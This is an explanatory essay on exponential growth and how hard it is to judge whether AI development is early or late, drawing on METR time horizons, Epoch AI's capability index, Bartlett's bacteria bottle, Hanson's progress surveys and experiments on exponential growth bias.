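# Exponential growth and the difficulty of judging how early we are in AI development

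## Exponential growth and the three AI trends it is applied to

Exponential growth is growth by a constant factor in each equal period of time. Researchers have found roughly this pattern in three artificial intelligence (AI) trends: the amount of computation developers use to train a model, the difficulty of the tasks models can complete, and how much people and firms use them. Informed observers mostly agree that growth has been fast, but disagree about whether it is now near its beginning or its end.

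In February 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that nothing in the previous three years had surprised him more than the public's failure to notice how close the end of the exponential was. By this he meant the arrival of what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center", to which he gave a 90% chance within ten years. At about the same time Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, told investors on an earnings call that "we are in the beginning phases of AI diffusion", and spoke of "early innings". The chip maker Nvidia (2026) told its customers that the construction of AI data centres "is just beginning".

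Nadella and Amodei could both be right, because Nadella was speaking of the spread of AI through the economy and Amodei mainly of what the models can do. Amodei treats these as two separate fast exponentials, with diffusion depending on capability. All three companies also have something to sell, so their remarks are weak evidence about how far along AI is, though they do show how loosely people use the word "early".

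"Early" can mean that little time has passed since a starting point. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, counted this way in December 2026 when he reminded an audience that ChatGPT had launched just four years before. The result depends on the starting point chosen. Patel described to Amodei the view of someone who counts progress from 2012 and expects a human-like agent by 2035, which would put 2026 past the midpoint.

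"Early" can also mean that only a small fraction of some goal has been reached. The investment analyst Dan Ives put the figure at 10% to 15% of "the AI revolution", as reported in Financial Express' *‘Only 10-15% through AI revolution’* (2026). Such a percentage makes sense only against a stated total, and a revolution has no defined total. Finally, a speaker may mean that many doublings are still to come, however much time has passed. Amodei's remark concerns this third meaning, since he claims that few doublings remain before the point he has in mind. The three meanings can give different answers about the same curve.

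### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

The formula for exponential growth is

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/d)

where x₀ is the value at the start, t is the time since then and d is the doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. In plain words, the quantity doubles again and again, and every doubling takes equally long. Any constant growth factor converts into a doubling time: if a quantity grows by a factor g each year, it doubles every log 2 / log g years. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. Growth of tenfold a year amounts to a doubling every 3.6 months.

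Exponentially growing numbers soon outgrow an ordinary chart, so researchers usually plot them on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples. The distance from 1 to 10 is the same as the distance from 10 to 100. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on this scale, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

| Doubling times elapsed | Value | Added during the last doubling time | Height on a logarithmic axis, at 1 cm per doubling |
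|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 0 cm |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 cm |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 cm |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 3 cm |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 5 cm |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | 10 cm |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 524,288 | 20 cm |

On a linear axis with one centimetre per unit, the value in the last row would be more than ten kilometres up. Suppose the goal is 1,024. After five of the ten doublings needed, half the time has passed, but the quantity is only about 3% of the goal. One person could call that moment early and another could call it halfway, even if they agree on every number in the table.

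Real quantities run into limits. Amodei conceded as much about his own company's revenue, which cannot grow tenfold a year forever because "the GDP is only so large", and he guessed that the curve would bend somewhat during 2026. The standard description of growth towards a limit is the S-curve, or logistic curve:

x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here K is the ceiling, r determines how fast the quantity grows, and m is the date of the inflection point, when growth per unit of time peaks and the quantity is exactly half of K. Well before m, the 1 in the denominator is negligible, so growth is almost exponential, with a doubling time of (ln 2)/r. After m, growth slows and the quantity levels off near K.

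Hyperbolic growth departs from the exponential in the opposite direction:

x(t) = C / (T − t)

where C is a constant and T is a fixed future date. In plain words, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at date T. If the first doubling takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that three months, so that an endless series of doublings fits into two years. No physical quantity can do this. A hyperbola that fits some data well is therefore a description of acceleration that must fail before T arrives, though it may hold for a good while first.

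Which of these curves suits AI depends partly on how well each fits the data. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, describes an earlier comparison using models released between early 2019 and March 2025. An exponential fit the growth in their ability to complete long tasks much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. METR set the logistic curve aside because it had seen no slowing so far. This supports using the exponential to summarise the data, but it is a much weaker reason to expect exponential growth to continue.

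### What the three trends measure

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Compute doesn't directly measure how capable the resulting model is, but it matters because many developers believe that models trained with more of it perform better. Amodei told Patel that he still holds a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, that clever new methods matter little compared with a few ingredients. Raw compute is first on his list, followed closely by the quantity and quality of data. He added that results on mathematics contests and many other tasks improve log-linearly with the length of training, so each time the training is multiplied by a given factor, the score rises by a roughly fixed amount. If so, developers have to keep multiplying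 the length of training to improve scores at a steady rate.

Current training compute is hard to state because the developers of closed models (those that outsiders cannot download) publish little about it. According to a reply in the discussion under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, data on closed models is much more limited, especially for recent ones, and models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP (ten million billion billion operations) count as small. The largest current models presumably used more than that, but the reply does not indicate how much more.

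AI capability has no natural unit, so METR measures it with the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure using 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, such as picking which of four files is likely to contain a password, and the longest take around 30 hours.

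To estimate a time horizon, METR first has skilled people attempt most of the tasks to establish how long each one takes. In the original study, they made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. For most tasks, METR defines the length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. An AI agent, which is a model with software that lets it run commands and use tools, then attempts the same tasks, currently six times each. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, relating the agent's probability of success to the human length of the task. The probability falls as tasks get longer, and the length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's time horizon. The logistic curve describes one agent's performance on tasks of different lengths, so its shape does not imply that horizons will level off over the years.

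Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, according to the values that Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) took from METR's data file in October 2026. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours. At an 80% success rate, the horizon falls to about 70 minutes. METR has since added a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, and warns that its present tasks cannot support reliable measurements above 16 hours. Estimating a horizon requires tasks that the agent fails, and a strong enough agent fails few of them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 on METR's current set of tasks.

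The "12 hours" figure measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. They also fail at some tasks below their horizon. METR reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times used to set the horizon represent people who are new to the work. When Kwa and colleagues looked at problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the code. The same agent would have a much shorter horizon if it were measured against the maintainers. A constant error of this sort shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing the doubling time, so the doubling time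 is more reliable than the horizon itself.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, does without human working times. It starts from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near the maximum. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined many benchmarks by means of one equation:

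score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. Ho and colleagues used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still receive comparable values if other models link the benchmarks on which each has a score.

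The equation does not determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, as does stretching the scale and flattening the slopes to match. Ho and colleagues set both by convention, giving one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The public index (ECI) uses a different convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As with degrees Celsius, differences on the scale are meaningful but ratios are not, so these scores do not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own an abstract number, and translates it into expected scores on particular benchmarks.

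A single number also hides differences in kind. On a coding benchmark Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the equation predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that involves images. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that companies optimise for different things. As a summary of general ability the index seems serviceable all the same, and it agrees fairly well with METR's measure, which comes from different tasks and a different method. Among models that have both values, capability on the Ho scale predicts the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). The fitted relation is

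time horizon = exp(3.69 × C_m − 4.58)

with the horizon in minutes. Each rise of about 0.19 in capability thus doubles the predicted horizon. A steady climb in the index, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year since September 2024, goes with exponential growth in the time horizon. Whether capability "grows exponentially" therefore depends on which of the two measures one has in mind.

Adoption is the share of people or organisations that use AI. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Unlike the other two quantities, adoption has a known ceiling of 100%, so it cannot double from 53%. Revenue, or the amount of work each user gives to AI, can keep multiplying long after nearly everyone uses it, so anyone who says adoption is early has to specify whether they mean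 the share of users, revenue or work per user.

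## Why no point on an exponential curve is early or late in itself

An exponential curve has no feature that sets one date apart from another. To see why, write A for the value at whatever date someone has labelled zero, so that x(t) = A · 2^(t/d), and then look s years further along:

x(t + s) = A · 2^((t + s)/d) = 2^(s/d) · x(t)

If a quantity doubles every d years, waiting s years only multiplies every value by the same constant, 2^(s/d). With a doubling time of one year, a ten-year wait multiplies every value by 1,024. Like switching from kilograms to grams, this changes the numbers on the vertical axis but not the shape of the curve. This property is called shift invariance.

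Suppose one person studies an exponential trend in 1990 and another studies it in 2020, and each takes the current value as the unit. Both draw a curve that stands at 1 today, stood at ½ one doubling time ago and will stand at 2 one doubling time from now. Without dates, the two graphs are identical. Only exponential curves have this property. On an S-curve the percentage growth rate falls as the ceiling approaches, and on a hyperbola it rises as the final date approaches, so the changing rate gives some information about position on the curve. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), the physicist Theodore Modis contrasts the S-curve, which has a ceiling and a centre point to serve as references, with the exponential, which grows at the same percentage rate everywhere.

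The value A doesn't mark a beginning either. The curve keeps halving as you follow it back in time but never reaches zero, so the start date, like the end point, has to come from something other than the curve.

### The "knee" of the curve

Where an exponential curve appears to bend depends on the scale of its vertical axis. In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) wrote that the capacity of information technology, and the rate at which people replace one basic technique with another, were both beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable. His illustration has a linear vertical axis that ends at 160, with an arrow pointing to the bend. If the axis had ended at 160,000, the curve would have looked flat at that spot and bent about ten doublings later. Modis drew one exponential on four vertical scales, and the apparent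 knee moved from time 70 to time 7.

One could define the knee exactly as the point where the drawn line bends most tightly, which is where it climbs at about 35 degrees. On a square chart covering ten doublings, that point is at a tenth of the full height, 3.3 doublings before the right-hand edge. Stretching the vertical axis by a factor of two moves it one doubling time earlier. Its position depends only on the chart's proportions and the number of doublings shown, not on what is growing. Anyone who redraws the chart each year to cover the latest ten doublings will find the knee the same 3.3 doublings before the present.

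Kevin Kelly uses this point against Kurzweil in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his website, The Technium. He reproduces charts by Philip Winston in which a curve seems to go vertical thirty years out. When Winston extends the curve by ten years and rescales the axis, the stretch that looked vertical looks almost flat, and a new stretch looks vertical. Kelly concludes that the take-off appears to be "just about now" from any date on the curve.

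That is correct for exponentials, but part of Kelly's case concerns a different curve. He shows Kurzweil's chart of the intervals between major events in evolution and technology, which Kevin Drum, a writer for the Washington Monthly, had extended to the present. The chart has logarithmic scales on both axes, and Kelly mistakes its straight line for exponential growth. The intervals shrink roughly in proportion to the time left before the present, so the rate of events is hyperbolic. Unlike an exponential, a hyperbola has a special date, but here that date is the present only because Kurzweil counted time backwards from it.

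The recent past also looks steep for a reason that has nothing to do with drawing. Start from 1 and add up the growth in n successive doublings:

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1

If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles n times, the next doubling adds 2^n, slightly more than all the earlier doublings combined. An exponentially growing quantity has therefore gained half its present value in the last doubling time and 99.9% of it in the last ten. At METR's doubling time of 131 days for AI time horizons, ten doublings take a little over three and a half years. As long as this trend holds, people at any date will find that time horizons were about a thousandth as long three and a half years earlier, and they may conclude that nearly all the growth has happened in their own time.

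### Bartlett's bottle

In *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (1978), the physicist Albert Bartlett showed how different the same growth looks once it has a limit. He imagined bacteria that divide every minute. One bacterium goes into a bottle at 11:00, and the bottle is full at noon. It is half full at 11:59, a quarter full at 11:58 and 3% full at 11:55. In general, it is 2^(−m) full m minutes before noon.

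Bartlett asked when an average bacterium would first realise that space was running out, and said the question has no single answer. At 11:55, 55 minutes into the hour the bacteria take to fill the bottle, 97% of it is still empty. He compared this with a letter to a newspaper in Boulder, Colorado, in which the writer saw no problem with population growth because the valley had fifteen times as much open space as developed land. With one-sixteenth of its land developed, the valley was at the same stage as the bottle at 11:56, four minutes before it is full.

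In the last part of the story, some bacteria look for more room and discover three empty bottles at 11:59. They now have four times the original space, but all four bottles are full at 12:02, two minutes after the first would have filled. Multiplying the available space by M adds log₂ M doublings, so even a thousandfold increase would have added only about ten minutes.

11:55 is late only because of the size of the bottle. If the same bacterium had started in a bottle 1,024 times as large, that bottle would fill at 12:10. At 11:55 the two populations would be equal in size and growing equally fast, but the first would have five minutes left and the second fifteen. Someone with perfect records of the population since 11:00 could not tell which bottle it was in without knowing the bottle's size.

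To apply the clock to oil, Bartlett needed more than the growth curve. He used an outside estimate that the 48 contiguous United States would yield 190 billion barrels in all. Producers had extracted 96.6 billion of them by 1972, or 50.8%, so he put the "petroleum time" at one minute before noon. Given that estimate, the clock fairly describes the share used, but it would mislead as a forecast because, by his own account, production had grown exponentially only until about 1930. Without steady doubling, the second half of a stock can last much longer than one doubling time.

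### Fraction completed and doublings remaining

If a quantity has reached a fraction f of its goal and keeps doubling, the number of doublings left is

n = log₂(1/f)

A quantity at 1% of its limit needs about 6.6 doublings to reach it. Kurzweil illustrates this with a lake whose owner sees lily pads on less than 1% of the water and leaves for a few weeks' holiday. While he is away the pads double seven times, a 128-fold increase, and cover the whole lake.

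A small fraction is thus poor evidence that the goal is far off. A Substack essay, *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress*, goes further and claims that the rate of growth matters, not the progress so far, but a forecaster needs to know both. The rate gives only the length of each doubling, and the number of doublings left depends on the current level and the goal.

Kurzweil's main real example is the Human Genome Project, the effort to sequence all human DNA. In his book, he writes that biochemists in 1990 had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the genome and thought it natural to expect the whole to take a century or longer, although the plan allowed fifteen years. In another version, quoted in Fortune, the project had completed 1% after seven years and critics called the goal impossible. The two versions are consistent if output doubles every year. Starting from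 0.01% in the first year, the total after seven years is 1.3%, and the work ends during the fourteenth.

The official record roughly supports Kurzweil's account. The project's plan for 1998 to 2003, published by the US National Human Genome Research Institute, put the completed share at about 6%. Yearly doubling from 0.01% gives only 2.6% after eight years, so the project was ahead of Kurzweil's curve. From 6%, four doublings remained, and researchers finished in April 2003, a little over a year per doubling. These are only a few data points, and the first, 0.01%, rests on Kurzweil's word. Still, someone who assumed in 1998 that work would continue at the average rate of the first eight years would have expected it to finish in about 2123.

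The genome project is a favourable case, though. A genome has a definite length, so "6% complete" is well defined. The planners also had reasons to expect faster work. New technology and their experience with large-scale sequencing led them to bring the finishing date forward by two years, though they still called the goal "highly ambitious, even audacious". Kurzweil also picked a project that finished. A project that doubled its output for seven years and then stalled at 1% would have had the same record up to that point.

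### Hanson's survey

The economist Robin Hanson, an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, drew the opposite conclusion from similarly small percentages. After a conference on probabilistic AI, he guessed in *AI Progress Estimate* (Hanson, 2012) that his old field had come 5% to 10% of the way to human-level ability in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. Several other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. Hanson inferred that at least a century remained "at current rates of progress", and perhaps a great many centuries.

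Until 2017, he kept asking researchers he met about progress in a subfield as people had conceived it twenty years earlier. Most answers were between 5% and 10%. Wendy Hall gave less than 1% for computer-assisted training, and Claire Cardie gave 20% for natural language processing. Boi Faltings said that programs for solving constraint problems had already passed human level twenty years earlier. The table shows how much the results depend on how one extrapolates from these answers. Its last column assumes a five-year doubling time only for illustration, because a percentage of progress over twenty years isn't enough to determine a doubling time.

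| Share of the distance covered in 20 years | Years left if progress is linear | Doublings left if progress is exponential | Years left at one doubling every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,980 | 6.6 | 33 |
| 5% | 380 | 4.3 | 22 |
| 10% | 180 | 3.3 | 17 |
| 20% | 80 | 2.3 | 12 |

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, from a project that studies AI forecasts, applied the linear method to all of Hanson's answers. This method divides twenty years by the fraction covered and subtracts the time already elapsed. The median result was 372 years from 2020. An answer of 5% in 2012 gives this figure, since it implies 400 years in total, of which twenty had passed by 2012 and another eight by 2020.

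Extrapolating in a straight line was a reasonable use of the first answers Hanson received, so it would be too quick to call it the lake owner's mistake. He asked about acceleration, and the people he consulted in 2012 had seen none. If progress had been exponential on the scale they had in mind, twenty years should have been enough for them to notice. The later answers fit a straight line less well. Of the nine respondents whose answers about acceleration AI Impacts has, four reported it, all in 2014 or later, and three of those four placed it within the previous five years.

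A larger survey in 2016 gives stronger evidence against the straight line. AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers what share of the distance their area had covered since they entered it, and used 107 of the answers. Extrapolating from these in the same way gave a median of 36 years from 2020, a tenth of Hanson's figure, and 67% of respondents said that progress was accelerating. The estimate was 24 years for researchers with less than ten years in their area and 142 years for those with at least twenty.

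Newcomers and veterans who extrapolate from the progress they have seen would estimate the same time to the goal if progress were linear, but different times if it were exponential. Suppose that a field doubles its progress every five years and is now a tenth of the way to its goal. A researcher who started twenty years ago has seen the field cover 9.4% of the distance that remained then, and a linear extrapolation gives another 192 years. A colleague who started five years ago has seen it cover 5.3%, which gives another 90 years. If the doubling continues, the field will reach its goal in under 17 years. The survey shows the same pattern, though AI Impacts notes that newer researchers may overrate recent work, and only eight respondents had twenty years' experience.

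Cardie's answer, extrapolated linearly, puts human-level language processing in 2093. That is hard to reconcile with the agents METR now tests, which take written instructions and complete software tasks that take skilled people hours. In a later interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson still thought AI was at least a century away. Both he and Kurzweil had an end point in mind. Progress on the genome can be measured by counting letters, but "5% of the way to human level" has no unit, so nobody can check afterwards whether the remaining 95% took four doublings or nineteen more steps of the same size.

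### Where the end point comes from

A date is early or late only if it differs in some way from other dates on the same curve. Measured relative to its level at a given date, an exponential curve looks the same from every date, so nothing in the curve itself can make a date early or late. That judgment requires an end point, or at least a starting point, and a pure exponential has neither. Anyone who calls the present early or late has therefore assumed one, knowingly or not.

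Kurzweil (2006) accepts most of this in his reply to Kelly, *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*. He grants that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" mathematically, but argues that its consequences differ from point to point. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three years, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million, the same number of doublings, and changed how much of the world communicated.

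Kurzweil is right about this, and it matters more in practice than the mathematics does. But the difference between the two periods comes from the world around the network. Eighty million nodes is a large number relative to the number of people who could be connected. Kurzweil has replaced the knee, which is a feature of how the curve is drawn, with a threshold, a level at which effects change, and a threshold needs its own evidence. Modis had warned that if a knee just means a level most observers consider high, their judgement is a source of bias.

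Modis went further and tried to work out from the knee where growth would end. He argued that every real exponential is the early part of an S-curve, so he compared the level at which growth first seemed explosive with the eventual ceiling. That level was 28% of the ceiling for world population (taking 1950 as the start of the explosion and nine billion as the ceiling), 10% for American oil, and 3% for the number of transistors on a chip. He concluded that less than a hundredfold growth remains after any knee. In the abstract of *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), he later set the knee at no more than about 13% of the ceiling.

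The rule is much weaker than it looks. Modis chose the population and oil knees by judgement, and the population figure drops from 28% to 8% if the explosion began in the seventeenth century, as some historians hold. Some of the agreement may also come from the charts, since a curve of ten doublings on a square plot bends most sharply at a tenth of its height, whatever the data. He also had to know or assume each ceiling before he could compute a percentage.

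People disagree much more about where the limits to real growth lie than about whether they exist. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay by a computational neuroscientist, begins with bacteria that multiply until they reach the side of the dish, and says the relevant question is when the curve for AI will flatten. The author expects it to flatten at around human-level knowledge, give or take a factor of ten, because of a lack of computing power, data and quick experiments. A reader who replied also expected an S-curve, but one that levels off far above human ability. They disagree about how much learning algorithms can improve and how fast an AI could gather new knowledge. Evidence on those two questions would help show where the ceiling is, whereas another doubling would not.

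## Whether people and forecasters underestimate exponential growth

Two people who agree about the limits of AI can still expect very different things of the next few years if one of them misjudges how much a few doublings add up to. Psychologists call this mistake exponential growth bias. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, define it as the tendency to treat exponential functions as linear when judging them intuitively. Experiments have found it in students and in the general public. Several writers believe it also explains why people expect too little of AI, but this is harder to establish.

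### Extrapolating a series of numbers

In the best-known experiment, from 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed participants an index that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over five consecutive years, and asked what it would be five years later. The index grew by a factor of about 2.72 a year, and at that rate it would reach about 22,000. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of participants gave less than half of the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

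A simple model fits the answers, as Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), explain. If a quantity really grows by a factor of e^b a year, people extrapolate as if the factor were

α · e^(βb)

β is the share of the growth exponent that a person takes into account, and α is a multiplier that doesn't depend on how fast the series grows. Someone who extrapolates perfectly has α = 1 and β = 1. For most participants, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. With α = 1 and β = 0.20, a person perceives growth of 22% a year in the series above and predicts about 400, as if the doubling time were five times as long as it is. Adding the last yearly increase five more times would give 613, so "linear" describes people's predictions only loosely.

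Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, treats the 1975 experiment as flawed research that scientists cited more and more after Covid arrived. One weakness is that the index values are rounded, so the first two suggest a yearly factor of only 2.33. A participant who applied that factor from 148 onwards would reach about 10,200, and would count as having underestimated by more than half despite extrapolating exponentially. But rounding can't explain answers below a tenth of the correct value, and later researchers found the same bias with other tasks.

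In those later experiments, researchers also tried to reduce the underestimation. Longer records did not help, according to Wagenaar and Timmers's 1978 paper *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. Showing people the inverse of the series, which decreases, works better. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students in Utrecht series that shrank by a constant factor, with thirty seconds for each. In the group that predicted future values, the median student's β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter of the group answered correctly. When a series falls from 22,026 to 403 in four years, most of the drop has already happened, and the next values have to lie between 403 and zero. Timmers and Wagenaar suggested, for example, telling the public how many litres of petrol a dollar buys instead of how fast prices rise.

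Stating a doubling time instead of a percentage also helps people estimate exponential growth. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) asked people how an outbreak of 974 cases would develop over thirty days. One group read the daily growth rate and the other read the equivalent doubling time. Between 102 and 116 people answered each version of each question.

| Question | Correct answer | Median answer, given growth rates | Share who underestimated | Median answer, given doubling times | Share who underestimated |
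|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases at 9% a day, or doubling every 8 days | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 65% | 15,000 | 41% |
| Cases at 26% a day, or doubling every 3 days | about 1 million | 15,000 | 90% | 256,000 | 67% |
| Cases avoided by slowing from the faster rate to the slower | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 94% | 82,000 | 87% |

If cases double every three days, they double ten times in thirty days, and a patient person can count through the doublings. Working out the same growth from a rate of 26% a day means raising 1.26 to the thirtieth power, which hardly anyone can do in their head. Even when people were given doubling times, two-thirds of them underestimated the faster outbreak.

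People underestimate exponential growth less when it is plotted on a logarithmic axis. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), 122 people each extrapolated twenty graphs of an epidemic. They underestimated the growth most when the axis was linear and the epidemic was well advanced, and came close to the right values when the axis was logarithmic. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (2022), Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene tested 521 people with scatterplots. Participants extended straight lines accurately but underestimated noisy exponential growth, and a logarithmic axis reduced the error.

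Researchers usually publish AI trends as doubling times and on logarithmic axes, the two forms that produce smaller errors. Forecasters who work from such charts should be less prone to the bias than the people in these experiments. But they may still have it, since researchers have also found it in people with mathematical training and in people paid for correct answers.

### Loans and coronavirus cases

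Stango and Zinman looked for the bias outside the laboratory. They used American surveys from the 1970s and 1980s that asked people how much they would repay in total on a $1,000 purchase in twelve monthly instalments, and then what interest rate that implied. If someone answers $1,200, the true annual rate is about 35%, rather than the 20% that seems obvious, because the borrower repays part of the loan every month and owes little more than half of it on average. Stango and Zinman measured a household's bias by the size of its error on this question.

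Households with more exponential-growth bias borrowed more, saved less and preferred shorter loans, even after Stango and Zinman controlled for many other household characteristics. General carelessness with money could still explain this correlation, but it would probably have increased every kind of debt. Levy and Tasoff (2015) point out in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* that, as Stango and Zinman's model had predicted, biased households did not have more long-term debt relative to their income.

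Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, ran three online studies with American participants in the second half of March 2020, while the outbreak was growing. In the first, participants estimated the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. Their average estimates rose in almost a straight line and understated the growth over the period by 45.7%. The estimates were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so participants were not simply underestimating the size of the outbreak. Conservatives' estimates rose less steeply than liberals'. If people make the same mistake about AI, they will remember the systems of a few years ago as better than they were.

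In the second study, half of the participants first read a three-sentence warning that many people wrongly imagine steady growth, and that the number of patients was doubling every three days. Their estimates curved upwards more than the control group's, though still less than the real figures, and they were more supportive of social distancing. The warning contained a fact as well as advice, so we can't tell from this study which of the two caused these differences.

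The third study avoids that problem. Everyone read the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then estimated the number fifteen days ahead. Half of the participants first had to write down four intermediate estimates, three days apart. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of the people who estimated only the final number, and they too supported distancing and a lockdown more strongly. Evidently, many people could not picture five doublings, a 32-fold increase, from the doubling time alone, and going through them one at a time helped.

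### Early Covid as a comparison for AI

Julian Schrittwieser, who works at Anthropic and earlier helped to build AlphaGo at DeepMind, compared AI to the pandemic in an essay of 27 September 2025. According to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*, he likened talk of an AI "bubble" to the reaction in early 2020, when politicians and journalists dismissed the pandemic even though anyone could have worked out its timing and scale from the trend. He used several sets of test results to argue that AI was still improving exponentially. In his view, critics see that AI still makes mistakes in tasks such as programming and conclude that it will never do them as well as people, although a few years earlier it could hardly program at all.

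*Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* draws the same parallel, which it credits to the philosopher Will MacAskill. It describes news reports in which experts called alarm premature because the virus had infected only 300 people outside China. The experts made the lake owner's mistake of judging the future by the small share affected so far.

But Covid also shows how soon an extrapolation can fail. By the end of March 2020, the United States had recorded about 200,000 cases, and the number was doubling every three days. At that rate, cases would have exceeded the country's population in early May, after eleven more doublings. Growth slowed long before that, largely because people changed their behaviour as hospitals filled up. People who extrapolated the curve in February were right that the virus would spread around the world, but they would have been badly wrong if they had extrapolated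 it for another three months.

Piper (2024), in *How to predict AI wrong*, raised a more basic objection, that nobody forecast Covid from the trend line alone. Forecasters estimated how contagious the virus was and how likely countries were to contain it. Each infected person infects some average number of others, so while almost everyone is still susceptible, new cases are proportional to existing ones and growth is exponential. The size of the population sets a ceiling. For AI, Piper thought neither drawing trend lines nor mocking them could settle whether bigger models would soon do everything people can. She added that measures of general reasoning were too poor to support a trend line. METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's ECI, both published since, partly address that complaint, but they measure improvement without explaining it.

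Scott Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, expects AI to keep improving for some time but concedes that AI forecasters have less to work from than epidemiologists. An epidemiologist can forecast from the infection rate, the recovery rate and the number of people left to infect. AI forecasters know what data centres cost and how they work, but not how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data. Nor does anyone know why scaling laws (the regularities that link bigger training runs to better performance) hold, or whether they might stop holding.

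The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because people understood Covid less well at the time than they do in retrospect. *Conflating Convenience with Correctness*, a pandemic-era post on Amar Bhidé's website, accuses epidemiologists of hubris for assuming that they knew the equation for infections and that its parameters would stay fixed. It also notes that one could have fitted an exponential just as easily to the audiences of internet companies in 1999. Even so, an epidemiologist in February 2020 could explain why cases would keep doubling unless immunity or behaviour changed, whereas the belief that AI time horizons will keep doubling rests mainly on their having doubled so far.

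Someone who doubts that AI trends will continue may still understand the arithmetic of exponential growth. In the experiments, the growth was given. Timmers and Wagenaar asked what would happen "if nothing will stop this decreasing trend", and Schonger and Sele stated the rate. A forecaster of AI has to judge whether anything will stop the trend. Some critics deny that there is an exponential trend at all, as in the conference paper *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026). If these critics are wrong, exponential growth bias would not be the reason.

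People can also underestimate AI without misjudging a growth rate. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) collects forecasts by people who assumed that future AI would do the same kinds of tasks as the AI of their day. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that computers could perform a task only if a programmer could specify the procedure for it, and deep learning soon proved them wrong. Andrew Ng's 2016 table of AI's abilities did not include programming, mathematics or answering questions. Hanson's survey relied on the same assumption.

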